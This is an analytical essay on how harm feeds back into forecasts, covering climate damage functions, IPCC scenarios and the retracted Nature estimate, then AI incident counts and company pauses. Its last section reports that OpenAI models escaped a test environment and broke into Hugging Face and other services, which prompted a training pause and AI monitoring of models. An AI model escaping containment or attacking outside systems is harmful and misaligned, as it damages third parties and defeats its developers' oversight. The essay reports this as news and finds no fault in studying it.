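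| Share of output lost to damage in 2100 | 4.4% | 2.3% |

In 2100, the planner allows 16% of the emissions that the economy would otherwise cause, compared with 78% under current policies. The planner's emissions are therefore about 80% lower for the same output. This reduction is roughly sixty times as large as the one from the direct channel, which was about 1.3%.

The strength of that response depends on damage and on a value judgement about how much to discount future consumption. The social cost of carbon in 2020 is $32 if the planner discounts at 5% a year and $485 at 1%. In the working paper's runs, the planner prevents 30% of emissions in 2050 at the 5% rate and 72% at the 1% rate, with the same damage function. A modeller could therefore double the response to harm by changing the discount rate, without any new evidence about harm or governments.

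Barrage and Nordhaus use the planner's choice as a benchmark for judging other policies, not as a prediction. It assumes that every country takes part from 2025 and puts the same price on emissions, which they call highly optimistic. They expect real policies to diverge, and in the working paper they wonder whether the world will get "a dog's breakfast of taxes, cap-and-trade, exclusions, subsidies, and regulations". The year 2025 has passed without a worldwide carbon price.

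The working paper gives two interpretations of a planner in an economic model, as a standard for what people ought to do or as a shortcut for simulating competitive markets. The shortcut makes some sense for ordinary investment, because someone who buys a machine gets most of the benefit, but much less sense for emissions, because someone who burns a tonne of coal bears almost none of the damage.

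Barrage and Nordhaus use the baseline run to describe the world as it is, but in that run climate damage has no effect on policy. They assume an average carbon price of $6 a tonne that grows by 2.5% a year, and the price would stay the same if they made the damage function ten times harsher. Neither run shows how governments will react to climate damage, because governments don't react at all in the baseline and react perfectly in the other run.

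The planner also responds to anticipated harm. It knows in 2025 what warming will cost in 2100, and it cuts emissions to prevent those losses. Governments that waited for the losses to occur would start cutting decades later, when much of the warming was already unavoidable.

### Scenarios that run one way

DICE is one of several cost-benefit models, which weigh the cost of cutting emissions against the damage from warming. Some of these models divide the damage more finely than others. The 2010 version of DICE has two kinds of damage for the whole world, while a model called FUND has fourteen kinds across sixteen regions, according to a comparison by the US National Academies.

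The IPCC's scenarios come mainly from a different family of models, called process-based models. These represent the economy in more physical detail, including the power plants, fuels and farmland that different regions use. Modellers usually choose a policy or a temperature goal and calculate which energy sources and land uses would go with it, rather than asking how much warming is worth preventing.

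*Climate Impacts in Scenarios* (Tebaldi, O'Neill and Byers, 2026) describes how climate researchers pass results from one group of modellers to the next. The first group starts with assumptions about population and economic growth and works out emissions and land use. The second feeds these into Earth system models, which are large simulations of the atmosphere, oceans and land, to find out how the climate changes. The third uses the changed climate to estimate effects on things such as harvests, health and water supplies. Nobody then passes these effects back to the first group, so the losses don't change the growth it assumed.

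Some process-based models include particular effects of warming, such as lower crop yields or less water for hydroelectric dams. But most of them take economic growth as a fixed input, so these losses can't shrink the economy as a whole. If heat ruins a region's wheat, the model makes up the shortfall with wheat from elsewhere, and total emissions hardly change.

The next IPCC report will rely on seven scenarios that Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*. They asked the modelling teams to leave out the effects of climate change on society and ecosystems.

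The first reason is double counting. Suppose the world would produce 100 units without warming, and warming reduces that by 5%. If the scenario already includes this loss, its output is 95. A researcher who uses the scenario to estimate the cost of warming takes off another 5% and gets about 90.

The other reason is that the models cover only some of the effects. A scenario that included failed harvests but not floods would describe neither a damaged world nor an undamaged one, and the result would depend on which effects each team could model.

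Van Vuuren and colleagues call the scenarios plausible only on the assumption that climate change has no impacts. They say this assumption matters most for the hottest scenarios, where the impacts would be largest. "No deliberate slowdown" is the same kind of condition in an AI forecast. Van Vuuren and colleagues also report growing demand for fully consistent scenarios, and they encourage modelling teams to produce extra ones that include impacts.

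One well-known scenario is already out of date, partly because it left out reactions to climate change. SSP5-8.5, the highest-emissions path in the previous round, assumed rapid economic growth powered by fossil fuels and no new climate policy. Van Vuuren and colleagues now consider emissions that high implausible, because renewable energy has become cheaper, governments have introduced climate policies, and emissions have grown more slowly than the scenario required. Those policies were partly a reaction to climate change, although mostly to the harm that people expected. The new high scenario has lower emissions than SSP5-8.5, even though it assumes that governments roll back current policies. Across the new scenarios, warming in 2100 ranges from about 1.5 °C to almost 3.5 °C.

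### What changes when modellers close the loop

O'Neill and Tebaldi helped write the request to leave impacts out, and in the same year they and Byers argued for including them. Tebaldi and colleagues think both the highest and lowest scenarios may be too extreme.

The high-end scenarios combine severe warming with fast economic growth. If the warming damaged the economy enough, people would produce less, use less energy and emit less, so the world might never reach the emissions in the scenario.

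Scenarios with little warming have a different problem. They rely partly on forests and other vegetation to take carbon dioxide out of the air. The models include the extra growth from more carbon dioxide, but rarely the droughts and wildfires that kill plants. If forests burn, they absorb less than planned, and the world warms more than the scenario allows. Including feedback from damage would therefore lower emissions in the hottest scenarios and raise net emissions in the coolest ones, which would narrow the range.

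Researchers have estimated the economic part of this. Woodard, Davis and Randerson (2019), in *Economic carbon cycle feedbacks may offset additional warming from natural feedbacks*, used the Kaya identity, which splits emissions into four factors:

emissions = population × GDP per person × energy per unit of GDP × carbon dioxide per unit of energy

"Economic carbon cycle feedbacks may offset additional warming from natural feedbacks" (2019) estimated how warming would change the factors that drive emissions, including energy use for heating and cooling. In a scenario with very high greenhouse gas levels, economic losses cut fossil fuel emissions by 13% over this century and lowered atmospheric carbon dioxide in 2100 by over 100 parts per million. The concentration in 2020 was about 416 parts per million. Warming also weakened the ability of oceans and forests to absorb carbon, which added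 about as much carbon dioxide as the economic losses removed. The two effects roughly cancelled, but only because people became poorer. A modeller who included only the natural feedback would overestimate the warming, and one who included only the economic feedback would underestimate it.

The 13% is about ten times the effect in the DICE calculation above. Part of the gap arises because DICE calculates emissions from output before subtracting climate damage. But even if emissions in DICE were proportional to net output, the 4.4% loss that Barrage and Nordhaus project for 2100 would reduce them by only about 6%, including the effect of lost investment. The rest of the gap must come from a hotter scenario, a higher estimate of how much warming reduces income, or both. The size of the direct channel therefore depends mostly on the damage function.

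More recent work points the same way but gives less idea of the size of the effect. Tebaldi and colleagues, citing two 2025 papers led by Vinca, report that modellers have begun to let climate damage lower GDP, and with it energy demand and emissions. Compared with a baseline without damage, emissions change enough to affect the climate by more than its natural year-to-year variation. The feedback is therefore detectable, but it could still be small compared with the difference between climate policies.

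Policy can also change how damage affects emissions. *Characteristics Of Human-Climate Feedbacks Differ At Different Radiative Forcing Levels* (2019) linked a model of human activity to a climate model in both directions. The feedback reduced cropland area in both a medium-warming and a high-warming scenario. In the medium scenario, a carbon price rewarded landowners for growing trees and energy crops on the freed land, and emissions from energy fell. The high scenario had no carbon price and so no such reward. A harm can thus have a larger effect where a policy already gives people a reason to change course, which is hard to represent with a response function that depends on harm alone.

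Technical problems also make it hard to include damages in these models. Some process-based models solve for all future years at once, as if everyone could foresee them. They suit slow changes, such as rising demand for air conditioning, because people in the model prepare in time, but they handle surprises badly. Others solve one period at a time, and the people in them know only the present and the past. These models can represent a sudden drought, but their people don't build reservoirs for predictable droughts. Most of the models also use time steps of several years and regions the size of half a continent, which are too coarse for a flood that may last days and affect one valley.

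Tebaldi and colleagues propose that several teams run the same experiment and compare results. In the first stage, each team would add the same damage function to its model, with a central estimate and upper and lower bounds. For simplicity, each team would take the warming from its earlier run without damage, use it to shrink the economy, and see how far emissions fell.

This first stage is deliberately inconsistent. It uses warming from emissions that the damaged economy would no longer produce. The shortcut probably overstates the effect, because lower emissions would mean less warming and less damage. If emissions still hardly change, the team can stop there. If they change a lot, a second stage would recalculate the climate as the simulation runs, so that emissions, warming and damage are consistent. Teams could then repeat the exercise with specific effects, such as losses of water,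 crops and outdoor work.

They want to keep the old scenarios alongside the new ones. Researchers who estimate impacts would still need scenarios without impacts, to avoid double counting, and comparing the two sets would show how much the feedback matters. Ye and colleagues measured the drop in AI investment the same way, by running their model with and without climate damage.

### Models in which people react

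In all of this work, emissions change either because damage shrinks the economy or because an ideal planner responds to it. A few researchers have instead tried to model how ordinary people and real governments might react.

In 2018, Brian Beckage and colleagues linked the climate model C-ROADS to a model of human behaviour. As the simulated world warms, extreme weather becomes more common, and people come to see climate change as a greater risk. Some of them then decide to cut their emissions. The behaviour model is based on a standard psychological theory of how intentions form, so their decision also depends on what they believe other people are doing and whether they feel able to change. Their lower emissions slow the warming, which affects how much extreme weather people see later.

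The climate model C-ROADS on its own projected 4.9 °C of warming by 2100. With human behaviour included, the projection ranged from 3.4 °C to 6.2 °C, depending on how people reacted. That 2.8 °C range is almost as wide as the 3.5 °C range from uncertainty about the physics of the climate. Adding behaviour can raise the projection as well as lower it, because people who feel little risk, or who see their neighbours doing nothing, may emit more than the modeller first assumed.

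The shape of people's response to extreme events was one of the assumptions that mattered most. People might react a little to each new disaster, or hardly react until disasters become common and then react strongly. It also mattered whether their changes lasted. Someone who insulates a house goes on saving energy after losing interest in the climate, while someone who decides to drive less can start driving again next month. A response function based only on how strongly people react would leave out this difference.

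Frances Moore and colleagues added politics in 2022. In their model, people's support for climate policy depends on the opinions of those around them and on the weather they experience. Governments respond to public opinion, some more readily than others. A new policy can also change opinion, and clean technology gets cheaper as more people use it. These effects reinforce each other, so at certain tipping points a modest shift in opinion leads to a policy that wins over more people and makes further policy easier.

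Moore and colleagues used past observations to rule out some settings and then ran their model 100,000 times. The runs fell into five groups, with warming in 2100 ranging from 1.8 °C to 3.6 °C above the 1880–1910 average. The groups differed mainly in how people perceived climate change, how cheap and effective clean technology became, and how responsive political institutions were. Barrage and Nordhaus project 3.6 °C if current policies continue. They measure warming from 1765, which makes their figure slightly higher than it would be against the 1880–1910 average. Even so, their projection is near the top of the range that Moore and colleagues found when governments could react.

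These models are closer than DICE to what a forecaster needs because they try to describe what people will do, not what they ought to do. They are also much harder to check. Researchers can compare a model of the oceans with measurements, but they have seen only a few decades of public reaction to climate change, at levels of warming far below those in the projections. Observations could only partly constrain Moore and colleagues' settings, and Beckage and colleagues had to try several shapes for the response to disasters because nobody knew the right one.

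Partly for such reasons, the IPCC's scenarios still leave these reactions out. Van Vuuren and colleagues mention the 2022 model among several recent attempts to assign probabilities to future emissions. They consider these attempts valuable but give no probabilities for their own seven scenarios, because such estimates rest on methods and judgements that many climate researchers don't share.

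## Why are climate damage functions criticised?

The strength of the feedback in a climate model depends mostly on its damage function, and economists' damage functions differ by a factor of ten or more. Most critics think the usual ones greatly underestimate the cost of warming. However, a paper in *Nature* erred in the other direction. It estimated losses about three times as large as earlier studies had found, and was retracted by its authors in December 2025.

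### A formula without a theory

In 1991 Nordhaus put the cost of 3 °C of warming at 1–2% of world output. According to The Economist's *Climate change presents major challenges in calculating its true costs*, he called this an "informed hunch". In *Climate Change Policy* (2013), the MIT economist Robert Pindyck argued that modellers still had little more basis for such estimates.

Scientists who estimate how much a doubling of carbon dioxide warms the planet can argue from physics. Nobody has a comparable theory of how much a warmer planet produces. The 2008 version of DICE calculated the share of output that survives warming as

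1 / (1 + π₁T + π₂T²)

where T is the warming and the modeller chooses π₁ and π₂. The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman suggested exp(−βT²) instead, and no economic principle favours either formula. Modellers usually choose the numbers so that the loss comes out at 1–2% for 2 °C and 2–4% for 3 or 4 °C, which is roughly what economists already believed. Nordhaus supported the choice by citing the IPCC's figure of 1–5% for 4 °C, but the IPCC had got that figure from a survey of the same kind of model. Pindyck calls these models "close to useless" for judging policy, because their equations make guesses look like knowledge.

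Modellers reply that leaving out the damage function is also a guess, because a model without one assumes warming does no harm, and hardly anyone believes that. A formula at least shows readers what the modeller assumed, so they can change it. Pindyck also accepts some rough numbers. He allows that the US government's estimate of $21 or $33 a tonne could be a starting point for a carbon tax, and suggests that experts try to agree on plausible sizes and probabilities for a climate catastrophe, as analysts did for nuclear war.

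*When Forecasts Meet Reality* (Emmerling, Waidelich and colleagues, 2026) tested whether forecasts are more accurate with a rough estimate of climate damage than with none. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) publishes five-year growth forecasts for most countries, and its forecasters have generally ignored changes in the climate. The researchers used nine damage functions to estimate each country's losses between 2011 and 2019, then adjusted the IMF's forecasts accordingly. Seven of the nine made the forecasts slightly more accurate. Before adjustment, the average error was 6.25% of a country's starting output. The best function reduced it by 0.36 percentage points, and the one in DICE-2023 by 0.06.

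This only weakly supports the modellers. The IMF's forecasts are usually too optimistic, so almost any pessimistic correction improves them. When the researchers subtracted the average error from every forecast, without any climate data, they removed 0.56 points, more than any damage function did. The optimism goes back to the 1970s, before the world had warmed much, so climate damage can't be its main cause.

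### From small warming to large warming

The world was about 1.5 °C warmer in 2023 than before industrialisation, and no modern economy has existed in a world 4 °C or 6 °C warmer. Modellers therefore fit a curve to estimates of the losses from small warming and use it to predict the losses from large warming. But very different curves fit the small-warming estimates equally well.

Weitzman gave a striking example in 2012, starting from a curve like the one in DICE at the time:

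loss = 1 − 1 / (1 + (T/20.46)²)

Weitzman then added one more term, chosen so that 6 °C of warming would destroy half of the world's output:

loss = 1 − 1 / (1 + (T/20.46)² + (T/6.081)^6.754)

| Warming | Loss with the first curve | Loss with Weitzman's extra term |
|---|---|---|
| 2 °C | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| 3 °C | 2.1% | 2.9% |
| 4 °C | 3.7% | 8.9% |
| 6 °C | 7.9% | 50% |

At 1.5 °C of warming, the damage curves differ by less than a hundredth of a percent of output, so existing data cannot show which is right.

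Keen, Lenton and colleagues (2021), in *Economists' erroneous estimates of damages from climate change*, criticise Nordhaus's 2018 estimate of a 7.9% loss of output by comparing it with the heat the human body can survive. People cool themselves by sweating, but when the air is hot and humid enough, sweating stops working and even a healthy person dies within hours. Keen and colleagues cite estimates that 3.8 °C of global warming would make Jakarta's heat and humidity deadly all year round, and that 5.5 °C would make New York's deadly on 55 days a year. They argue that an economy would lose more than 8% of its output if the places where people work became uninhabitable.

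The comparison is indirect. The figures for Jakarta and New York come from a 2017 study led by Camilo Mora, which counted a day as deadly if its weather resembled past days on which heat had killed people. By that measure, about 30% of the world's population already lives with at least 20 deadly days a year. People could still live in New York with 55 such days a year, and air conditioning would protect many of them. But the figures are a good reason to doubt the 7.9%, because a smooth curve fitted to mild warming doesn't capture harm that begins only above some threshold.

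Richard Tol, another climate economist, has defended the estimates on the grounds that different methods give similar results. Some researchers add up losses sector by sector, some compare places with different climates, and some ask experts. Sgouridis, Kaya and Csala (2016), in *Switching Economics for Physics and the Carbon Price Inflation*, reply that all these estimates cover a limited range of warming, so their agreement is weak evidence about damage at 6 °C.

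Comparing incomes across places with different climates may also understate the damage from global warming, because those places can trade with each other. Alaska and Maryland have similar incomes per person despite very different temperatures, but Keen and colleagues point out that Alaskans can buy grain from Iowa. If the whole world warms, Iowa warms too, and Alaskans may have nowhere else to buy it.

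The choice of curve matters even if the far end rarely does, as a defender of DICE could also argue. The model reaches only 3.6 °C by 2100 under current policies, but at that temperature the first curve gives a loss of 3.0% and Weitzman's gives 5.7%.

### One loss or slower growth

In DICE, climate damage lowers the level of output but not productivity growth. If warming slowed productivity growth, even a small effect would compound over time.

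Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and would grow by 2% a year without warming. After 50 years it would produce 269 units. If warming reduces the level of output by 2%, it would produce 264. If warming instead reduces annual growth by 0.2 percentage points, it would produce 244, which is 9.3% less than without warming. The loss from slower growth stays below 2% for the first ten years, but after a century it is 18% and still rising.

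Pindyck expects warming to affect growth because some of its effects, such as the destruction of an ecosystem, are permanent, and because money spent on sea walls and pumps is not available for research or new machines. In a 2012 paper, Melissa Dell, Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken looked for this effect in 50 years of weather and growth data from 136 countries. If a hot year lowers only the level of output, growth should rebound afterwards, as it does when a normal harvest follows a failed one. They found no rebound. In poor countries, a year 1 °C hotter than usual cut growth by about 1.3 percentage points, while in rich countries they found no clear effect.

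Frances Moore and Delavane Diaz put these estimates into DICE in 2015, changing only how warming affects the economy. The social cost of carbon rose from $37 a tonne to about $220, and the model's optimal policy now kept warming below 2 °C.

In DICE, climate damage never slows productivity growth, so the model can't produce a lasting collapse. Keen and colleagues showed this by raising the damage coefficient about 77-fold, until warming of 2.3 °C destroyed 98% of output. Consumption fell below $400 a year per person, yet the simulated economy eventually recovered and grew at close to its usual pace.

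Economists also object to growth effects. *A meta-analysis of the total economic impact of climate change* (Tol, 2022) distinguishes two ways of modelling them. If growth depends on temperature, a country that warms by 1 °C and stays at that temperature grows more slowly for ever. If growth depends on the change in temperature, it dips while the country is warming and then recovers, so the loss is permanent but limited. Tol finds the first version inconsistent with the rest of the research on climate damage and the second consistent in principle.

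This is hard to settle with data. In the sample that Emmerling and colleagues used, growth in output per person has a standard deviation of 5.6 percentage points, partly because of wars and commodity prices. That is 28 times the 0.2-point effect in the example above. Functions with gradual, cumulative losses fit 2011–2019 better than those with large responses to each year's weather, but Emmerling and colleagues say their test can't show how damage builds up over many decades.

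### Unlikely disasters

A very unlikely disaster can make up a large part of a damage estimate. In work published in 2000, Nordhaus considered the chance that warming would shut down the Atlantic current that helps to keep western Europe mild. As Keen and colleagues describe it, Nordhaus thought a shutdown might cost 25% of world output, later raised to 30%, and gave it a probability of 0.6% with 3 °C of warming by 2090. The average loss is therefore

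0.006 × 30% = 0.18% of output

But people will usually pay more than the average loss to avoid the risk of a ruinous one. Nordhaus estimated that they would pay 1% of output to avoid this risk at 3 °C of warming, about half of all the damage expected. At 6 °C, where he put the probability of a ruinous loss at 3.4%, they would pay 7%, which was most of the expected damage.

Weitzman took the reasoning to its limit in 2009. One part of the argument concerns the climate. Without feedbacks, a doubling of carbon dioxide would warm the world by about 1.2 °C. But warming also melts ice and puts more water vapour into the air, which causes further warming, so the eventual total is

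warming = 1.2 / (1 − f)

where f is the strength of the feedbacks. If f is 0.6, the world warms by 3 °C. If f is really 0.4, it warms by 2 °C, but if f is 0.8, it warms by 6 °C. An error of the same size takes off 1 °C in one direction and adds 3 °C in the other, so a modest uncertainty about f leaves a long tail of very hot outcomes. In 2013 Pindyck read the studies surveyed by the IPCC as implying a 5% chance of more than 7 °C. The IPCC has since become more confident, and in 2021 it put the very likely range at 2–5 °C.

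The argument also relies on how much people mind being poor. Economists generally assume that losing a dollar hurts more the less one has. In a common version of this assumption, the harm from keeping only a fraction c of one's consumption is 1/c − 1, so keeping a tenth causes a harm of 9, a hundredth 99, and a thousandth 999. If the chances of these outcomes are 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%, each adds between 0.09 and 0.1 to the expected harm. If the pattern continues, so does every worse outcome, and the total never stops rising. If the chances instead fell a hundredfold at each step, the total would settle at about 0.1. The result therefore depends on how fast the probabilities shrink for disasters that nobody has ever seen.

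Nordhaus replied in the same year, accepting that the choice of probability distribution matters greatly but arguing that the expected loss is unlimited only under narrow conditions. The probabilities have to shrink slowly enough as outcomes worsen, and the harm has to grow without limit as consumption approaches zero. Taken literally, the second condition means that a society should give up almost everything to remove a tiny chance of losing everything, which no society does. Pindyck also notes that a long tail of hot outcomes doesn't by itself justify strict climate policy.

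A modeller can avoid the infinite total by capping the harm. The total then depends on the cap and on how fast the probabilities shrink, and both are matters of judgement. It therefore makes sense to report the catastrophic part of an estimate separately, as Barrage and Nordhaus do with tipping points.

### Estimates that disagree

In 1994 Nordhaus published a survey of 19 people, most of them economists, about the damage from 3 °C of warming by 2090. Their best guesses ranged from no loss to a loss of 21% of world output, with a median of 1.9%. The natural scientists expected about 30 times as much damage as the economists who worked outside environmental economics. One scientist declined to answer and, according to Keen and colleagues, marvelled that economists were willing to put numbers on the effects of a single global temperature.

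Thirty years of research have brought little agreement. Nordhaus's own coefficient fell by a fifth between 2008 and 2018, before the increase in 2023. Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, have also produced different estimates. In 2017, Nordhaus and Andrew Moffat found a loss of about 2% of output at 3 °C, while Peter Howard and Thomas Sterner found 7–8%, or more if they included catastrophes. Howard and Sterner explored the gap in *Between Two Worlds* (2022), noting that Nordhaus had used both functions in a Nobel Prize paper to illustrate how uncertain the damage is.

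Two teams can use the same method on much the same literature and still disagree, because they have to decide which studies to include. Many published estimates are updates of earlier ones, so a team that includes them all counts some evidence several times. Some studies cover only goods and services with a market price, while others include deaths or lost species. Howard and Sterner's 2025 update, *Methodology Matters*, puts the loss at 3 °C of warming between 3.2% and 9.2% of output, excluding catastrophes, depending on whether the estimate includes effects on growth. These choices also affect policy, since the US Environmental Protection Agency used the 2017 Howard and Sterner estimate when it revised its cost of greenhouse gases in 2023 (Howard 2026, workshop slides).

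In a 2024 working paper, Adrien Bilal and Diego Känzig estimated far larger damage than any of these. They found that 1 °C of global warming lowers world output by 12%, compared with 0.35% in DICE-2023, and the resulting social cost of carbon is over $1,000 a tonne. Most earlier statistical studies compare each country's growth with its own temperature. Bilal and Känzig use the global average temperature, which they think better captures the extreme weather that hurts economies.

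A leading economics journal has accepted their paper, but their function did worst in the IMF comparison, increasing the average forecast error by 0.25 points. It also implied heavy losses between 2014 and 2019 in Canada, Japan, Egypt and Madagascar, where growth was much better than that. Emmerling and colleagues conclude that the function probably overstates damage in the short run. They don't claim to have refuted its long-run estimate, since the world warmed by only about 0.2 °C during their test.

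Some of the disagreement comes from the inputs to the damage function. When economists put the same population, income and warming into competing studies of the United States, the range of losses for 2100 became narrower and lower. Regional estimates are also sensitive to inputs. Many damage functions assume that cold places gain from warming and hot ones lose, so the result depends on a place's starting temperature. In *Building Interpretable Climate Emulators for Economics*, Eftekhari, Folini and colleagues (2025) found that switching from one map of present-day temperatures to another moved projected regional temperatures in 2100 by up to 3 °C, enough to turn some regions' projected gains into losses. Morris and colleagues made one of the first attempts to reconcile the competing global estimates in 2025, but there is still no agreed function.

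### A retracted estimate in central banks' scenarios

In April 2024 Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research published *The economic commitment of climate change* in *Nature*. They estimated that warming would lower world income by 19% within 26 years, compared with a world without climate change, and cost $38 trillion a year by 2049. They also projected a 62% loss of output by 2100. Their damage function was a compromise between a level effect and a growth effect. It assumed that bad weather lowers growth for up to ten years, after which growth returns to normal.

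In November 2024 the Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of central banks and financial supervisors, replaced the damage function in its climate scenarios with the one from the *Nature* paper (NGFS 2024). Banks use these scenarios to examine their exposure to climate change. The projected loss of world output in 2050 rose from 2% to 7% in the scenario that reaches net zero emissions by that year, and from 5% to 15% under current policies. Most of the increase came from the assumption that the effects of bad weather last for years.

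Retraction Watch (2025) describes two critiques published in *Nature* in August 2025. The first found anomalies in the economic data for Uzbekistan. Without that country, the estimate was close to those in earlier research. The second came from Christof Schötz, a researcher at the Technical University of Munich and the Potsdam Institute itself. Regions in the same economy tend to have good and bad years together, and Schötz argued that the paper had understated its uncertainty by treating them as independent evidence. He also argued that the results were not statistically significant after a proper correction.

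Kotz, Levermann and Wenz broadly agreed with the criticisms. Correcting the data and revising the method lowered their estimate only from 19% to 17%, but widened the range of uncertainty. The changes were too large for *Nature* to publish as a correction, so the three researchers retracted the paper on 3 December 2025 and planned to submit a new version. Schötz told Retraction Watch that the revision still ignored correlations between distant regions in the same economic zone. Kotz and colleagues answered that the correlations weaken with distance. In a statement through their institute, PIK (2025), they stood by their main conclusions, including that the damage outweighs the cost of ambitious climate policy.

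On the day of the retraction, NGFS (2025) told users to bear it in mind and promised an updated method for its next long-term scenarios, due at the end of 2026. Anyone who had used only the parts of the scenarios without climate damage could carry on as before, unless those parts came from the single "integrated" run. That was the only run in which climate damage fed back into the economy's path towards lower emissions, so the faulty estimate had affected everything in it.

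EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken* defends the field on the grounds that open criticism and correction are how good science works. That seems a fair defence of the researchers. But the NGFS first warned banks about the problem in August 2025, nine months after it released the scenarios.

### What the functions leave out

For the 1991 estimate, Nordhaus divided the US economy by how much each activity depends on the climate. About 3% of output came from highly sensitive activities such as farming, 10% from moderately sensitive ones, and 87% from activities that warming would hardly affect, including manufacturing, finance and government. The losses he could count came to about 0.25% of national income, and he raised this to about 1% to allow for everything else.

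Keen and colleagues think the 87% confuses climate with weather. A roof protects a factory from ordinary weather, but floods and wildfires can still destroy it. The factory needs workers who can live nearby, and electricity and materials from outdoor sites. Damage can also spread between sectors, which many models ignore. Sgouridis and colleagues give the example of farmland in Bangladesh. If the sea covers it, a model that treats farming and sea level separately will still count the crops.

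Other omissions, such as ecosystems, migration and much of the damage to health, are harder to price. Barrage and Nordhaus's allowance for unmeasured effects is probably better than nothing, but it is the same kind of judgement as in 1991.

Damage estimates could be too high because they don't fully account for adaptation. Most statistical studies measure how an economy responds to an unusually hot year, then apply the result to a permanently hotter climate. A farmer who loses one crop to a heatwave can plant a different one once hot summers become normal. But damage can also be worse in the long run. A farmer can pump groundwater through one drought, but the well may run dry over thirty years of droughts.

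Adaptation also costs money, so a model that assumes people adjust perfectly and for free will underestimate losses. NGFS left long-term adaptation and tipping points out of its 2024 scenarios. Omitting adaptation tends to make the estimated losses too large, while omitting tipping points tends to make them too small, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

Anyone who writes a new damage function, whether for the climate or for AI, can test it for the failures that critics found in these:

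- Another formula fits the existing data equally well but gives a very different answer where the model will be used.
- The function covers conditions far outside those in the data, or smooths over a threshold.
- It treats a lasting loss as a single one, or a temporary loss as permanent.
- It ignores rare disasters, or one disaster of unknown probability decides the total.
- The estimate changes a lot without one country, dataset or study.
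- The stated uncertainty treats connected events as independent.
- It counts unmeasured harms as zero, or counts the same harm twice.
- It assumes that people never adapt, or that they adapt at no cost.
- It predicts past events no better than a model with no damage, or than a simple constant correction.

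## Have incidents, lawsuits and insurers slowed AI deployment?

Since late 2025, harm from AI and fear of more harm have led companies to pause training, cancel a release and bar children from a chatbot. One company has agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, and insurers have begun to drop AI from ordinary business policies. Most of the companies' pauses were short or affected only internal work, and AI revenue multiplied in the same period. AI might still have spread faster without them. A forecaster can't estimate how much faster without knowing how much harm there was, and the available counts are poor.

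### What incident databases count

The AI Incident Database is a public list of events in which AI caused harm or nearly did. Anyone can submit a report, and editors filter the reports and group those about the same event into one incident. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that searches the web for news stories about AI harm and classifies them. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index gives 362 incidents for 2025, 55% more than in 2024.

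These counts depend heavily on who reports incidents. One person compiled half of the reports in the AI Incident Database, so the total could drop if that person stopped contributing, even if AI did just as much harm. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, note that most of the top contributors come from civil society. AI companies and governments contribute much less, though they learn of incidents that never reach the news. Wei and Heim contrast this with aviation, where a study estimated that US reporting systems capture 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft.

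A count of incidents also ignores their size. A database could give one entry each to three cases Allen lists: a chatbot's mistake that cost Air Canada 812 Canadian dollars, a $110 million defamation claim against Google, and Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

The OECD's monitor also lists reactions to harm, which is a further problem for anyone studying feedback. One entry is *OpenAI Slows AI Development After AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face* (2026). Another, *OpenAI Pauses Astra AI Model Over Autonomous Cyberattack Risks* (2026), concerns a precaution that OpenAI took before the model had harmed anyone. A modeller who used such entries to predict how companies react to harm would be using some of the reactions to predict themselves.

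Incident counts can also rise because reporting rules change. Illinois now requires developers of the most advanced AI to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. If those reports become public, the incident databases will grow whether or not AI does more harm.

A student team at a forecasting hackathon used the AI Incident Database to project that 6 to 11 times as many incidents will be recorded each year by 2030. Their model treats the years after about 2021 separately, because the count began to climb then, and assumes the expected count grows by a constant percentage each year. Over five years, the projection implies annual growth of 43% to 62%. Recorded incidents rose 55% in 2025, and five more years at that rate would multiply the count by about nine.

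The students tested the method by predicting 2022–2024 from earlier data. In 2024, when incidents surged, it did much better than a simple average of recent years, but it didn't beat that average every time.

Like the AI Futures Project's November dates, this projection assumes that reactions to AI harms will be only as strong as they were in the past. If lawsuits persuaded companies to withdraw their most harmful products in 2027, the forecast for 2030 would be the same. The students acknowledge that they leave out future policies, and that their model lets incidents rise for ever although adoption must eventually level off.

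### Pauses and cancelled releases

In July 2026, OpenAI models got out of a controlled test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that OpenAI then paused parts of its development over safety for the first time.

OpenAI says in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it paused reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It also stopped many research projects from running code or using the internet until they met stricter security rules. On 18 August, a month after the break-in became public, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

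The pause slowed research but had little effect on customers, because OpenAI kept working on the products it sells. Experts told Forlini that the computing power used to investigate the break-in had probably cost $4–15 million. OpenAI also has AI systems monitor its models during training and testing, which increases the computing power needed for the monitored work by roughly 20%. The pause ended after two weeks, but the extra computing power will be needed for as long as the monitoring continues.

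It's hard to say how much of this was a reaction to harm. Seetharaman reported for Reuters that the break-in prompted the pause, but OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". In its own account, OpenAI gave two reasons, the break-in and early evidence that Astra, a then-unreleased model, might be dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI had already committed in writing to pausing development if a model reached that level. Past harm and the fear of future harm both contributed to the decision, and a modeller has no obvious way to separate their effects.

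OpenAI said on 7 August that it would expand safety testing before releasing Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Less than four weeks later, on 3 September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations and promised it to paying customers within days.

Competitors also limited the effect of OpenAI's pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic didn't pause because it believed its safeguards already prevented the behaviour that had worried OpenAI. A customer who wanted a better model in August could have bought one elsewhere, so a pause at one company doesn't necessarily reduce total use.

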